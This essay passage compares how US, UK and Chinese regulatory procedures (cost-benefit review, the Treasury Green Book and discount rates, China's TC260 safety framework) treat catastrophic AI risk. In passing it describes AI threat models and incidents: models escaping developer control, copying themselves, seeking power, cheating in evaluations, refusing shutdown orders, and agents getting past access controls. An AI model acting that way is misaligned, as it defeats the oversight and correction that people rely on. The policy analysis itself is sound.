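Doubts about uncertain benefits now affect even air pollution rules, although scientists have studied the health effects of air pollution for decades. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that its usual estimates of the health benefits of cleaner air suggested more certainty than it had. It would stop expressing them in dollars while it looked for other methods, but would still report the reduction in emissions. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) defends the agency against critics who accused it of valuing life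 at zero. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits, so the missing figures do not legally decide the outcome. They may well affect it in practice, because the costs still appear in dollars, and officials, journalists and lobbyists read those first. If the EPA finds estimates of deaths from air pollution too uncertain to price, an agency would have little hope of getting a dollar value for preventing an AI takeover through the same system.

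The review remains in place. In October 2025 OIRA promised much faster decisions on measures that remove regulations, normally within 28 days, but new safety rules still go through the slower process. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, two researchers at the Tax Law Center, were still arguing that the required analysis gives little useful guidance for many tax and benefit rules.

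### The AI proposal that got closest

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a reporting rule for the developers of the most capable models. Companies would report every quarter on very large computing clusters and on any training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The bureau would then ask how they protected their models and what their safety tests had found.

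The bureau drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey companies about industries important to national defence, and from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This was a modest use of the statute, because the survey power covers collecting information and would hardly justify imposing a slowdown in AI development.

The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year and that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds. Even at $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million a year, a hundredth of the level at which Executive Order 12866 requires a full analysis. The bureau described the benefits in words, saying the government needed to know what the most capable models could do and whether they were safe and reliable enough for national defence. Because the cost was so low, the bureau did not have to give a probability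 of catastrophe, an estimate of the loss or a break-even figure, and it gave none of them.

The proposal therefore never tested how OIRA would treat a claim of catastrophic risk. It does suggest that inexpensive rules for gathering evidence are the easiest to get through review, since they need little benefit to justify them. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the bureau has not issued a final rule. A later administration could revive the proposal under the Defense Production Act, but it would have to either repeal ten other rules or claim the national security exemption.

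### State laws and the White House accord

Congress has held hearings on catastrophic AI risk, but by October 2026 it had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones. State legislatures have acted instead, and they do not have to satisfy OIRA because Executive Order 12866 binds only federal agencies.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest case. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, including help with biological weapons, serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess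 and reduce such risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's legislators specified the size of the harm in SB 53 but not its probability. "Foreseeable and material" is a legal test, like "reasonably foreseeable" in the EU's AI Act, and a court can apply it without a numerical probability. California requires state agencies, but not the legislature, to prepare an economic assessment for major regulations, those with an impact above $50 million. If SB 53 had been a federal agency's rule, officials would have had to put at least its costs in a table and justify its benefits in words.

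New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee those developers. Illinois has also legislated on AI without any federal analysis. One of its laws, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, a harm for which there is much more evidence than for an AI takeover. State lawmakers did not choose which dangers to address based on how well those dangers could be measured.

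In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, saying that conflicting state rules hold back US companies. The task force can argue, for example, that a state law interferes with trade between states, but it cannot argue that California failed to do a benefit-cost analysis, because no federal law required one.

The White House also avoided its own procedure in its agreement with tech companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4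 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

Since no agency issued a rule, OIRA had nothing to review, and the accord had no published baseline, alternatives or public comment period. The government didn't have to state how likely a catastrophe was or how much an external auditor would reduce the danger. Skipping these steps was faster, but a company can stop complying, and the public cannot see what officials thought the promises were worth.

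If Congress turned the accord into a statute and told an agency to write the details, the agency would again have to follow the 2003 circular. It would have to estimate the cost of the audits, describe the benefit in words and probably calculate C/L. Congress could spare the agency much of the argument by naming loss of control as a danger it must address, since the gold-standard order makes an exception for what the law requires. Congress could also set the level of protection itself, leaving the agency only to find the cheapest way to reach it.

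## How does the UK Green Book treat rare and extreme harms?

A British minister who wanted to act on a warning about AI would face fewer formal obstacles than the head of a US agency, because Parliament can give her whatever powers she needs. Her officials would still have to write a regulatory impact assessment, using the Treasury's Green Book to compare the options. The February 2026 edition lets them recommend a rule even if nobody can put a monetary value on its benefits, but it gives them very little help in judging how much avoiding a catastrophe is worth.

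### How an official would use it

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) divides an appraisal into four stages: setting out the rationale and objectives, drawing up a long list of options, analysing a short list in detail, and choosing a preferred option. Suppose ministers are worried about AI models escaping their developers' control and ask an official to appraise a rule to prevent this.

She begins with the case for change, which has to explain why businesses cannot solve the problem themselves. She can draw on the Treasury's list of market failures. A developer that releases a dangerous model bears only a small part of the harm, which economists call an externality. Developers who would all prefer to go more slowly may also keep racing because each expects the others to, which is a co-ordination failure. She then writes a "theory of change", which explains step by step how the rule would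 reduce the danger and which she must support with evidence.

Next she describes "business as usual", meaning what will happen without the rule, including what companies will do voluntarily. The Treasury warns that overstating the risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and understating them does the opposite. For AI takeover, she would have no way of telling which mistake she was making.

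Her objectives must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. "Prevent an AI takeover" is hard to measure, because a year without a takeover could mean either that the rule worked or that there was never any danger. She could write instead that every developer of the most capable models must run agreed tests by a certain date. The Treasury prefers objectives about outcomes but accepts ones like this when a higher-level policy has already established the need. In its example, an appraisal of railway signals does not have to justify building the railway. Similarly, if ministers had already adopted a policy of guarding against loss of control, the appraisal of a testing rule would not have to prove that loss of control was likely.

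The long list should be broad, so she would consider voluntary agreements and subsidies as well as licences or a ban. The Treasury recommends workshops in which officials and outside experts rate each element of an option green, amber or red and write down their reasons. About five options usually reach the shortlist. One is always business as usual, and another is normally the "do minimum", which only just meets the objectives. A forced slowdown would probably appear, if at all, as the more ambitious version of the preferred option.

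At the third stage she estimates costs and benefits and corrects them for optimism bias, officials' tendency to expect too much from their own proposals. She raises the costs and lowers the benefits, if possible by the size of her department's past forecasting errors. No department has a record of forecasting AI disasters, so any figure she chose would be a guess. Finally she recommends the option with the best value for money, and ministers make the decision. The Treasury describes value for money as a "balanced judgement" that includes effects that have no price.

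### Benefits without a price

The Treasury wants officials to value effects in money if possible, count those they cannot value, and describe the rest in words. It says that effects on national security are "generally unmonetisable". It defines national security broadly, to include defence, energy, food, cyber security and public safety. This definition would easily cover an AI agent that attacks hospitals or helps someone make a biological weapon, as well as an AI takeover.

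This classification can change the method of analysis. When the main benefits of a proposal have no price, officials may use cost-effectiveness analysis, which prices only the costs. They usually assess defence proposals this way. The Ministry of Defence has to show that a new submarine is a good way to meet an objective that ministers have set, not that it lowers the probability of war by a stated amount. An AI rule assessed this way would not need any of the three numbers missing from Christiano's claim. But because this analysis takes the objective as given, it cannot show whether ministers are guarding against the wrong danger or spending too much to do so.

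The Treasury puts a price on small changes in the risk of dying. It says that leaving this price out would in effect treat human safety as worthless. Like the US figure, the price does not apply to the deaths of a whole population. An official could therefore use it to value a small number of deaths, but would have no price for a country losing control of its future.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a rule can still pass even if its costs exceed its priced benefits. Suppose a rule costs £50 million over its lifetime and has priced benefits of £30 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.6. According to HM Treasury, a proposal with a ratio below one may still be value for money if its unpriced benefits are significant. Officials must not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a threshold, but they should examine proposals with low ratios rigorously.

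One way to do so is to calculate a switching value, which works like the US break-even analysis. The unpriced benefits in this example must be worth at least £20 million. The official must then explain whether that is likely or unlikely "based on past evidence". No such evidence exists for a rule against AI takeover, so a strict reviewer could end the assessment at that point.

The official would do better to start with the smaller harms. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of cyberattacks, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion. People carried out that attack, but it shows what a serious break-in can cost. If the rule had even a one in 95 chance of preventing a similar attack, the expected benefit would cover the £20 million gap. A cheap rule could pass on that basis even if people disagreed about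 an AI takeover. A slowdown in AI development would cost far more, so she would need the claim about a takeover to justify it.

### Tail risks, ten years and UK residents

The Treasury's Green Book devotes one short paragraph to rare outcomes with extreme costs, and gives a pandemic as its example. It says officials should consider these tail risks "proportionately", and warns that the usual ways of showing uncertainty often miss them. One such method is the P90 value, a cost that only one in ten similar projects exceeds. It does not show how high the cost of that one project could be.

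The paragraph does not explain what a proportionate treatment would be. Elsewhere the Treasury says the effort put into a proposal should match its scale, cost, complexity and risk. A reporting rule for a dozen companies is small and cheap, which suggests a brief analysis, but the harm it addresses may be the largest any official ever considers, which suggests a detailed one. The official seems free to choose either.

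Officials can examine several plausible futures instead of inventing a probability. HM Treasury says that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective" and accepts that expected values may not be practical for every proposal. For climate change, it already requires officials to test any proposal that lasts until 2040 or beyond against warming of both 2°C and 4°C, and it says that nobody can assign probabilities to these scenarios. It could require similar tests for AI, for example by having officials appraise a new digital system for the health service on the assumption that hostile AI agents are common. It has not done so, and the climate scenarios rest on much better science than any account of an AI takeover.

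Officials normally appraise a regulation over ten years. That is long enough to include the takeover Christiano fears, but it would exclude a takeover in year 12 and most of what later generations would lose. Officials can agree a longer period with the Treasury for proposals with very long-lasting effects, such as vaccination programmes and nuclear waste storage, and an AI rule might qualify.

The calculation also covers only UK residents, apart from narrow exceptions such as foreign aid and service personnel posted abroad. UK residents make up less than 1% of the world's population, so an official would leave out more than 99% of the deaths in a global catastrophe. US agencies at least report effects abroad separately. The UK rule matters less here because the loss to UK residents alone would be enormous. The theory of change is a harder problem for a British official, who would have to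 show that a UK rule altered what American and Chinese companies did, since they make most of the largest models.

British law keeps the precautionary principle for environmental harm. The Environment Act 2021 requires ministers to have due regard to it, along with four other environmental principles, when they make policy. The duty does not extend to national security, so a minister regulating AI models to protect national security need not consider precaution.

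### The catastrophe inside the discount rate

The word "catastrophic" has had a formal place in Green Book appraisals for years, in the formula for the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance published in February alongside the main text, gives it in a form equivalent to

r = δ + μg + L

The first term, δ, is society's preference for having a benefit now rather than later, even if nothing else changes. The Treasury set it at 0.5%. The next term, μg, allows for rising incomes. The expected yearly growth in consumption per person, g, is 2%, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With μ = 1, this term adds 2%. The last term, L, adds 1% for "catastrophic risk", which brings the total to 3.5%.

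L accounts for the chance that a project's benefits never arrive. A disaster could destroy a new bridge, or leave too few people to use it. If there is a 1% chance every year that something wipes out the benefit, the chance that it survives for 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. A benefit of £100 in 30 years is then worth about £74 before any other discounting. The Treasury's 1% covers ordinary disruptions such as natural disasters as well as global catastrophes, so it is not an estimate of how likely the world is to end. It also includes a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well.

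This is reasonable for a bridge, because building it does not change the chance of disaster, but the formula gives a strange result for a measure meant to prevent the disaster. If the Treasury decided that AI had raised L from 1% to 2%, the discount rate would rise to 4.5%, and the present value of £100 received in 30 years would fall from about £36 to about £27. Sea walls and forests would look like worse investments. A rule to make AI safer would look no better, and any benefits it had in later decades would also be valued less.

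A simplified case shows the missing benefit. At a constant 3.5%, an endless income of £100 a year is worth £100 ÷ 0.035, or £2,857, today. If a safety rule cut L from 1% to 0.9%, the rate would fall to 3.4% and the same income would be worth £2,941, which is £84 more because the future would be more likely to happen. But the official has to apply 3.5% to both the rule and business as usual, so the £84 isn't counted. The Treasury doesn't forbid her to count the avoided catastrophe separately as a benefit of the rule, but to do so she would need probabilities that nobody can give her.

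The allowance for catastrophe, L, makes up a larger share of the discount rate for effects on life and health. The Treasury discounted these effects at 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. That removes μg and leaves δ + L, of which L is two-thirds. For appraisals that look more than 50 years ahead, the February guidance required a second calculation that dropped δ but kept L. The Treasury added it after the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, rejected impatience as a reason to move wealth irreversibly from future people to present ones.

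### The 2026 review

In December 2025 ministers commissioned the economists Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the discount rate independently. The aim was a fair view of the long-term benefits of "transformational investments", according to HM Treasury's *Chief Secretary appoints experts to lead review of Green Book discount rate*. Their report of 30 June 2026 changed both the numbers and the role of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, say that the old L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts, and they recommend separating the three.

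| | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of extra consumption (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare disasters (R) | No such term | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with other evidence | None | +0.125% |
| L | 1%, for catastrophic risk | 1%, for a project's link with the economy; −0.5% for "social insurance" |
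| Rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3%; 1.5% for "social insurance" |
| Value today of £100 in 50 years | About £20 | About £25; about £52 for "social insurance" |

The new term, R, is subtracted from the discount rate to allow for rare disasters, including deep recessions. Under the old formula, the possibility of disaster was a reason to give future benefits less weight. Freeman and Groom reason that people who fear a disaster want to save more for it, so a certain future benefit becomes more valuable today. R lowers their basic rate to 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey of experts and users, and other countries' guidance.

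Freeman and Groom keep 1% for L but give it a different meaning. Most public projects bring larger benefits when the country is prosperous, as a railway does when more people travel to work, and benefits that come mainly in good times should have a somewhat higher discount rate. Other projects bring benefits mainly in a disaster. Freeman and Groom call these "social insurance" and would give them a discount rate of 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified, and Freeman and Groom expect the Treasury to agree only in exceptional cases.

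The definition covers measures against "severe downside systemic risks to society", and "project" includes regulations as well as investments, so a rule against AI catastrophe is a natural candidate. The other condition, that the benefits be greatest during an acute economic decline, is harder to meet because the danger from AI may grow fastest during a boom that AI has caused. An advocate would answer that the test is how well off people are when the rule's benefits arrive, and that people in a world heading for an AI takeover would soon be very badly off.

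The lower rate would help less than it seems, because officials already discounted lives saved at 1.5%. It would mainly raise the value of other losses, such as economic damage. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate and instead assume that the money value of health rises over time, which they say makes no material difference.

Someone also has to estimate a future benefit before a lower discount rate can increase its value. Freeman and Groom seem to recognise the limits of their tool, since they want detailed analysis instead of a standard rate for the most complex projects. In a passage on environmental losses, they say that real options methods, which put a value on keeping choices open, deal better with irreversible outcomes such as extinction. These methods usually need probabilities too, as HM Treasury points out, and can make an analysis look more accurate than it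 is.

The Treasury announced in September that it would cut the standard rate to 3%, according to the radio station WDEZ, and promised a full response at the Budget. On 28 October it published a 19-page response and updated its discounting guidance, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) and a companion notice. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and they will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026). The university's announcement does not list the recommendations, so it does not establish whether ministers accepted the 1.5% rate. The 3% figure alone does not show how the Treasury now treats catastrophe, because keeping the old formula and lowering the growth forecast to 1.5% would also produce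 a 3% rate.

### The National Risk Register

British officials also assess extreme harms outside cost-benefit analysis. The Cabinet Office keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The January 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to severe space weather.

For each risk, officials and outside experts write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely variations. They rate its likelihood in five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks. They also rate its impact from minor to catastrophic, taking account of deaths, economic losses, disrupted services and several other effects. Economic losses fall into broad money bands, but nobody puts a monetary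 value on the deaths or adds all the effects together. The 2023 edition's pandemic scenario had up to 840,000 deaths in the UK, a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of between 5% and 25%.

Departments use the scenarios to decide what to prepare for, such as how many hospital beds or how much emergency power the country might need. Probability bands suit a harm whose probability is poorly known, because experts can choose a band more easily than a precise figure. They still need a rough estimate, though, and an expert who thought an AI takeover had an even chance of happening would put it in the top band, while a sceptic would put it in the lowest.

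The method is also weak on extreme harms. The highest band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,500 people would get the same score as one that killed everybody. The word "reasonable" also excludes variations that officials consider highly unlikely, and many officials would probably put an AI takeover in that category.

For years before Covid-19, UK planners had put a pandemic near the top of their list of risks, but they prepared mainly for influenza. In July 2024 the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, criticised its reliance on a single worst-case scenario, and recommended considering a wider range. A single scenario would probably be an even poorer guide for AI, because nobody can list the possible events with any confidence.

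The public register has no scenario for loss of control of an AI system. The 2023 edition described AI as a chronic risk, which builds up over time, rather than an acute one, which calls for an emergency response. It said that advances in AI could increase harmful disinformation or, if the country handled them badly, reduce its economic competitiveness. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks that includes AI. Some of the register's acute scenarios, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, could involve AI agents, but they would look much the same if people carried them out. The classified version may contain more.

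An entry in the register shows a reviewer that the government already takes a danger seriously, and an official could use it to start her case for change. Because the register has no scenario for loss of control, an official who wants to act on that danger has to establish it herself. Even with an entry, no one is committed to spending money, and a department that wants funds or a new rule still has to go through the Green Book.

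### AI policy without a statute

The government's main policy document on AI regulation is the March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not propose a new regulator or any immediate legislation. It mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger that the government would monitor centrally.

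The impact assessment published with the white paper compared four options, much as the Green Book requires. The first, the baseline, was no change in UK rules while the EU went ahead with the AI Act. Under the second, existing regulators would follow the principles as advice. Under the third, they would have a legal duty to have regard to the principles, with central support. The fourth was a central AI regulator with mandatory requirements for businesses. Officials preferred the third, though the white paper put off the legal duty. The assessment did not estimate the probability or cost of a catastrophe. Like the Commission's assessment of 2021, it dealt with AI in general, and officials did most of the work before people had much experience of ChatGPT.

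In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That November, at the international AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models and researches their dangers. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias and free speech. It has become one of the best sources of evidence on what AI agents do, with work such as its 2026 report on unsanctioned actions. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no statutory power over companies, which let it test their models voluntarily.

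Setting up an institute was an easier decision than regulating. It cost public money but placed no duties on companies, and the government would still have gained expertise if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Such a measure works reasonably well whichever expert is right, but by itself it does little to stop a company that ignores the institute's findings.

The Conservative government said in February 2024 that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once people understood the risks better. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's programme, said that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation. Ministers never introduced the bill. Press reports attributed the delay to a dispute over copyright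 and a wish not to clash with the Trump administration.

Ministers never published an AI bill for officials to appraise, so the Green Book did not defeat it. The Green Book's rules would have allowed officials to recommend one, given how they treat national security and benefit-cost ratios below one, but they could not make ministers regard the danger as urgent.

A label on HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* page on its progress one year later indicates that Keir Starmer's government, which made the promise, left office in 2026. The UK has since continued without a statute. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier models, although the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier. A week later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive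 AI bill and a single regulator. The committee cannot compel ministers to act. Its proposal goes further than Labour's 2024 promise, and the single regulator resembles the option that officials rejected in the 2023 impact assessment.

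## How does China's state-led approach decide which AI dangers count?

China has regulated AI services since 2022, and companies there have to satisfy a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public, which the UK does not require. But Chinese officials publish much less of the reasoning behind their rules than British officials do. Outsiders have to work out which dangers count from who makes the decisions, what ideas and laws guide them, and what companies have to do.

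### From a leader's speech to a company's checklist

Authority over AI starts at the top of the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, chairs its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both the commission's office and a government regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC usually issues AI rules together with ministries. Six other bodies signed its 2023 rules on generative AI, including the police ministry and the commission that plans the economy.

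Much of the technical work goes to TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity that works under the CAC. In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the dangers of AI and suggests measures against each. It issued a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyberattacks, helped produce the second. Laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also contributed.

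The CAC described the third version of the framework in words that Xi had used two months earlier. In July 2026 Xi gave a speech opening the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The second of his four points was to "strengthen risk awareness" and ensure that AI is safe and controllable, which he said meant keeping it under human control at all times, according to am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) carries the CAC's announcement, which gives the framework's guiding principle in the same Chinese words. The repetition shows that the drafters wanted to be seen following Xi. It does not show whether his speech changed the content, because they had already published two versions.

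National standards are then supposed to turn the framework's recommendations into technical requirements, regulators in fields such as health or transport to adapt them, and companies to build them into their procedures. The CAC can also issue its own binding rule to address a concern.

### Three working ideas

Three phrases recur in Chinese policy documents on AI. The most common is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*). *Anquan* means both safety and security, so one word covers an AI takeover, a stolen database and a political rumour. The phrase means that officials should pursue economic growth and *anquan* together. China's Cybersecurity Law has included it since January 2026. The 2023 rules on generative AI use a close variant, that the state gives equal weight to development and security.

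The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) calls for equal emphasis on development and security. Its principles also include a call to "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and one that makes preventing risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". An official could quote these principles to support a slowdown or to oppose one, so officials need more guidance when development and security conflict.

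"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维, *dixian siwei*) means working out the worst outcome and preparing for it. In January 2019 Xi told senior officials to use it and to guard against both "black swans", disasters that nobody expects, and "grey rhinos", dangers that people see coming but ignore. In May 2023 the party's National Security Commission added "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维, *jixian siwei*) and, at the same meeting, called for better governance of AI safety. This is the idea most favourable to someone with Christiano's warning, because officials can consider how bad things could get without needing a probability.

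China's approach resembles the maximin rule but leaves far more to the people in charge, who decide which outcomes are unacceptable and can pursue growth as long as they avoid them. A published safety target works in much the same way, except that Chinese leaders do not publish their limit. They could set it at losing control of AI, of public opinion, or of both.

The third phrase is "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎, *baorong shenshen*). The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote it into a regulation on the business environment that took effect in January 2020. Under Article 55, officials must leave new technologies and industries enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety, and must not simply ban them or leave them unregulated. The 2023 generative AI rules commit regulators to the same approach, and TC260 listed it first among its principles in 2024. This approach allows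 regulators to act on weak evidence if the action is mild. Halting AI development until it is proven safe would be hard to reconcile with Article 55.

### What Chinese law asks when the harm is uncertain

China's nearest equivalent to a general procedure for difficult decisions is the State Council's 2019 interim regulation on major administrative decisions. Before a local government adopts a major plan, policy or public project, its officials must usually consult the public. On technical matters, they must also have experts assess whether the proposal is necessary, feasible and scientifically sound, and they should look for experts who disagree with one another. If the decision could harm social stability or public safety, officials must assess whether the risk is controllable. Leaders may go ahead if they consider it controllable, but otherwise they must first change the proposal until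 it is.

Assessors may use qualitative methods to judge whether a risk is "controllable", so they could reach a conclusion without a probability. But the test covers only the risks of acting. A city might have to assess whether a large AI project could endanger the public before approving it, but would not have to assess the danger of doing nothing about AI. The European Commission's guidance on precaution, by contrast, asks officials to compare the risks of acting with those of not acting.

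The regulation binds local governments directly, while national ministries only draw up their own procedures with reference to it. It also excludes emergency decisions, fiscal and monetary policy, and government law-making, so it would not cover a CAC rule on AI models. A separate regulation on how ministries make rules requires a public comment period, normally at least 30 days, and allows ministries to bring in experts.

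Chinese law comes closest to the EU's precautionary principle in biology. The Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, lists "risk prevention" (风险预防, *fengxian yufang*) as a principle, right after coordinating development and security. Chinese lawyers use the same term to translate "precautionary principle". The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only legally established organisations in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval or register with the authorities. The law therefore restricts dangerous research before anyone has been hurt. People who used an AI system to help design a pathogen might fall under this law, but it does not cover loss of control over AI.

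The 2014 revision of the Environmental Protection Law uses a weaker phrase, "prevention first" (预防为主, *yufang weizhu*). Environmental lawyers distinguish prevention, which deals with harms that people already understand, from precaution, which deals with suspected ones. The 2014 text gives officials no instructions for handling a harm that scientists cannot yet confirm.

Cost-benefit analysis plays a small part. In 2004 the State Council told officials to explore it for government legislation, especially on economic matters. Under the 2019 regulation, those preparing a major decision should analyse its costs and benefits "as needed". Ministries seldom publish such an analysis with their rules, and no office like OIRA sends a rule back because its benefits look too small. A rule against AI takeover would therefore not be rejected because nobody had put a monetary value on its benefits, but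 officials also do not have to explain why they have not made such a rule.

### The framework's three versions

The first two versions of the framework differ most on two kinds of catastrophe and on how to grade risk.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists could obtain such knowledge from models that look up documents while answering |
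| Proposed measures | Keep sensitive data out of training; trace who uses AI systems and for what | Keep sensitive data out of training |
| Loss of human control | The last risk on the list, among the ethical risks | The first subject in a new appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Proposed measures | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | People keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations |
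| Graded risk | Grade AI systems, and register those above an unstated level of computing and reasoning capacity | Five levels, from low to extremely serious |

In its 2024 description of lost control, TC260 warned that AI might gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". Apart from self-awareness, this is close to the takeover that Christiano describes. But to address this risk, TC260 said only that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors should have effective emergency controls. An unreleased model running on its developer's own computers would not obviously fall into any of those sectors.

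Version 2.0 gave the danger more prominence and added concrete tools. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, regards the attention to extreme risks as one of the most important changes. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further in a commentary on the CAC's website, calling the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" and counting humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework protects. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, reported that trustworthy AI must avoid "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". These accounts all come from participants or official media, who had reason to present the new version as an advance.

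The change on weapons was smaller than it looks. Sheehan and Singer describe the warning in version 2.0 as perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that training gives models knowledge with military uses. But the main remedy was already in version 1.0 in nearly the same words. It also does not fit the new warning very well, because removing documents about nerve agents from the training data does little to stop a model that can look them up when a user asks.

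The five risk levels depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Because intelligence counts, a very capable system could rank as dangerous before anyone has used it for something sensitive, which the EU's 2021 proposal did not allow. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

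Version 3.0 came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and deals at length with AI agents. The most detailed account is a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, which describes an appendix that would give every agent its own identity and only the access it needs, require a person to approve high-risk operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is retired. The commentary compares this to hiring, supervising and dismissing an employee. The drafters also discuss models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down. Version 3.0 also adds a regulatory sandbox with conditions under which companies are exempt from liability. Limits on access might have hindered OpenAI's agents in July, though those agents also got past other controls.

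The new version still covers a much wider range of dangers than Western debates about catastrophe do. It includes threats to China's official ideology, damage to cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already agree with. Like the 2024 version, it also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies such as chips. It recognises loss of control as a danger but does not indicate whether that matters more than a shortage of chips.

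### The rules that bind companies

None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, but they expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into standards and regulations much faster. TC260 mapped out the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

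China's binding rules began with services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can do this have had to file details with the CAC. The 2023 rules extended this duty to generative AI services with the same potential, and also require a security assessment. During filing (备案, *bei'an*), regulators test the service and can make a company change it before launch, so in practice it works much like a licence. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process.

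A TC260 document of February 2024 listed the 31 risks that the assessment looked for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, and a model passed if at least 90% of its answers to a sample were acceptable. TC260 also asked companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, or help to make biological weapons. These dangers were not among the 31, so a model could pass without anyone testing for them.

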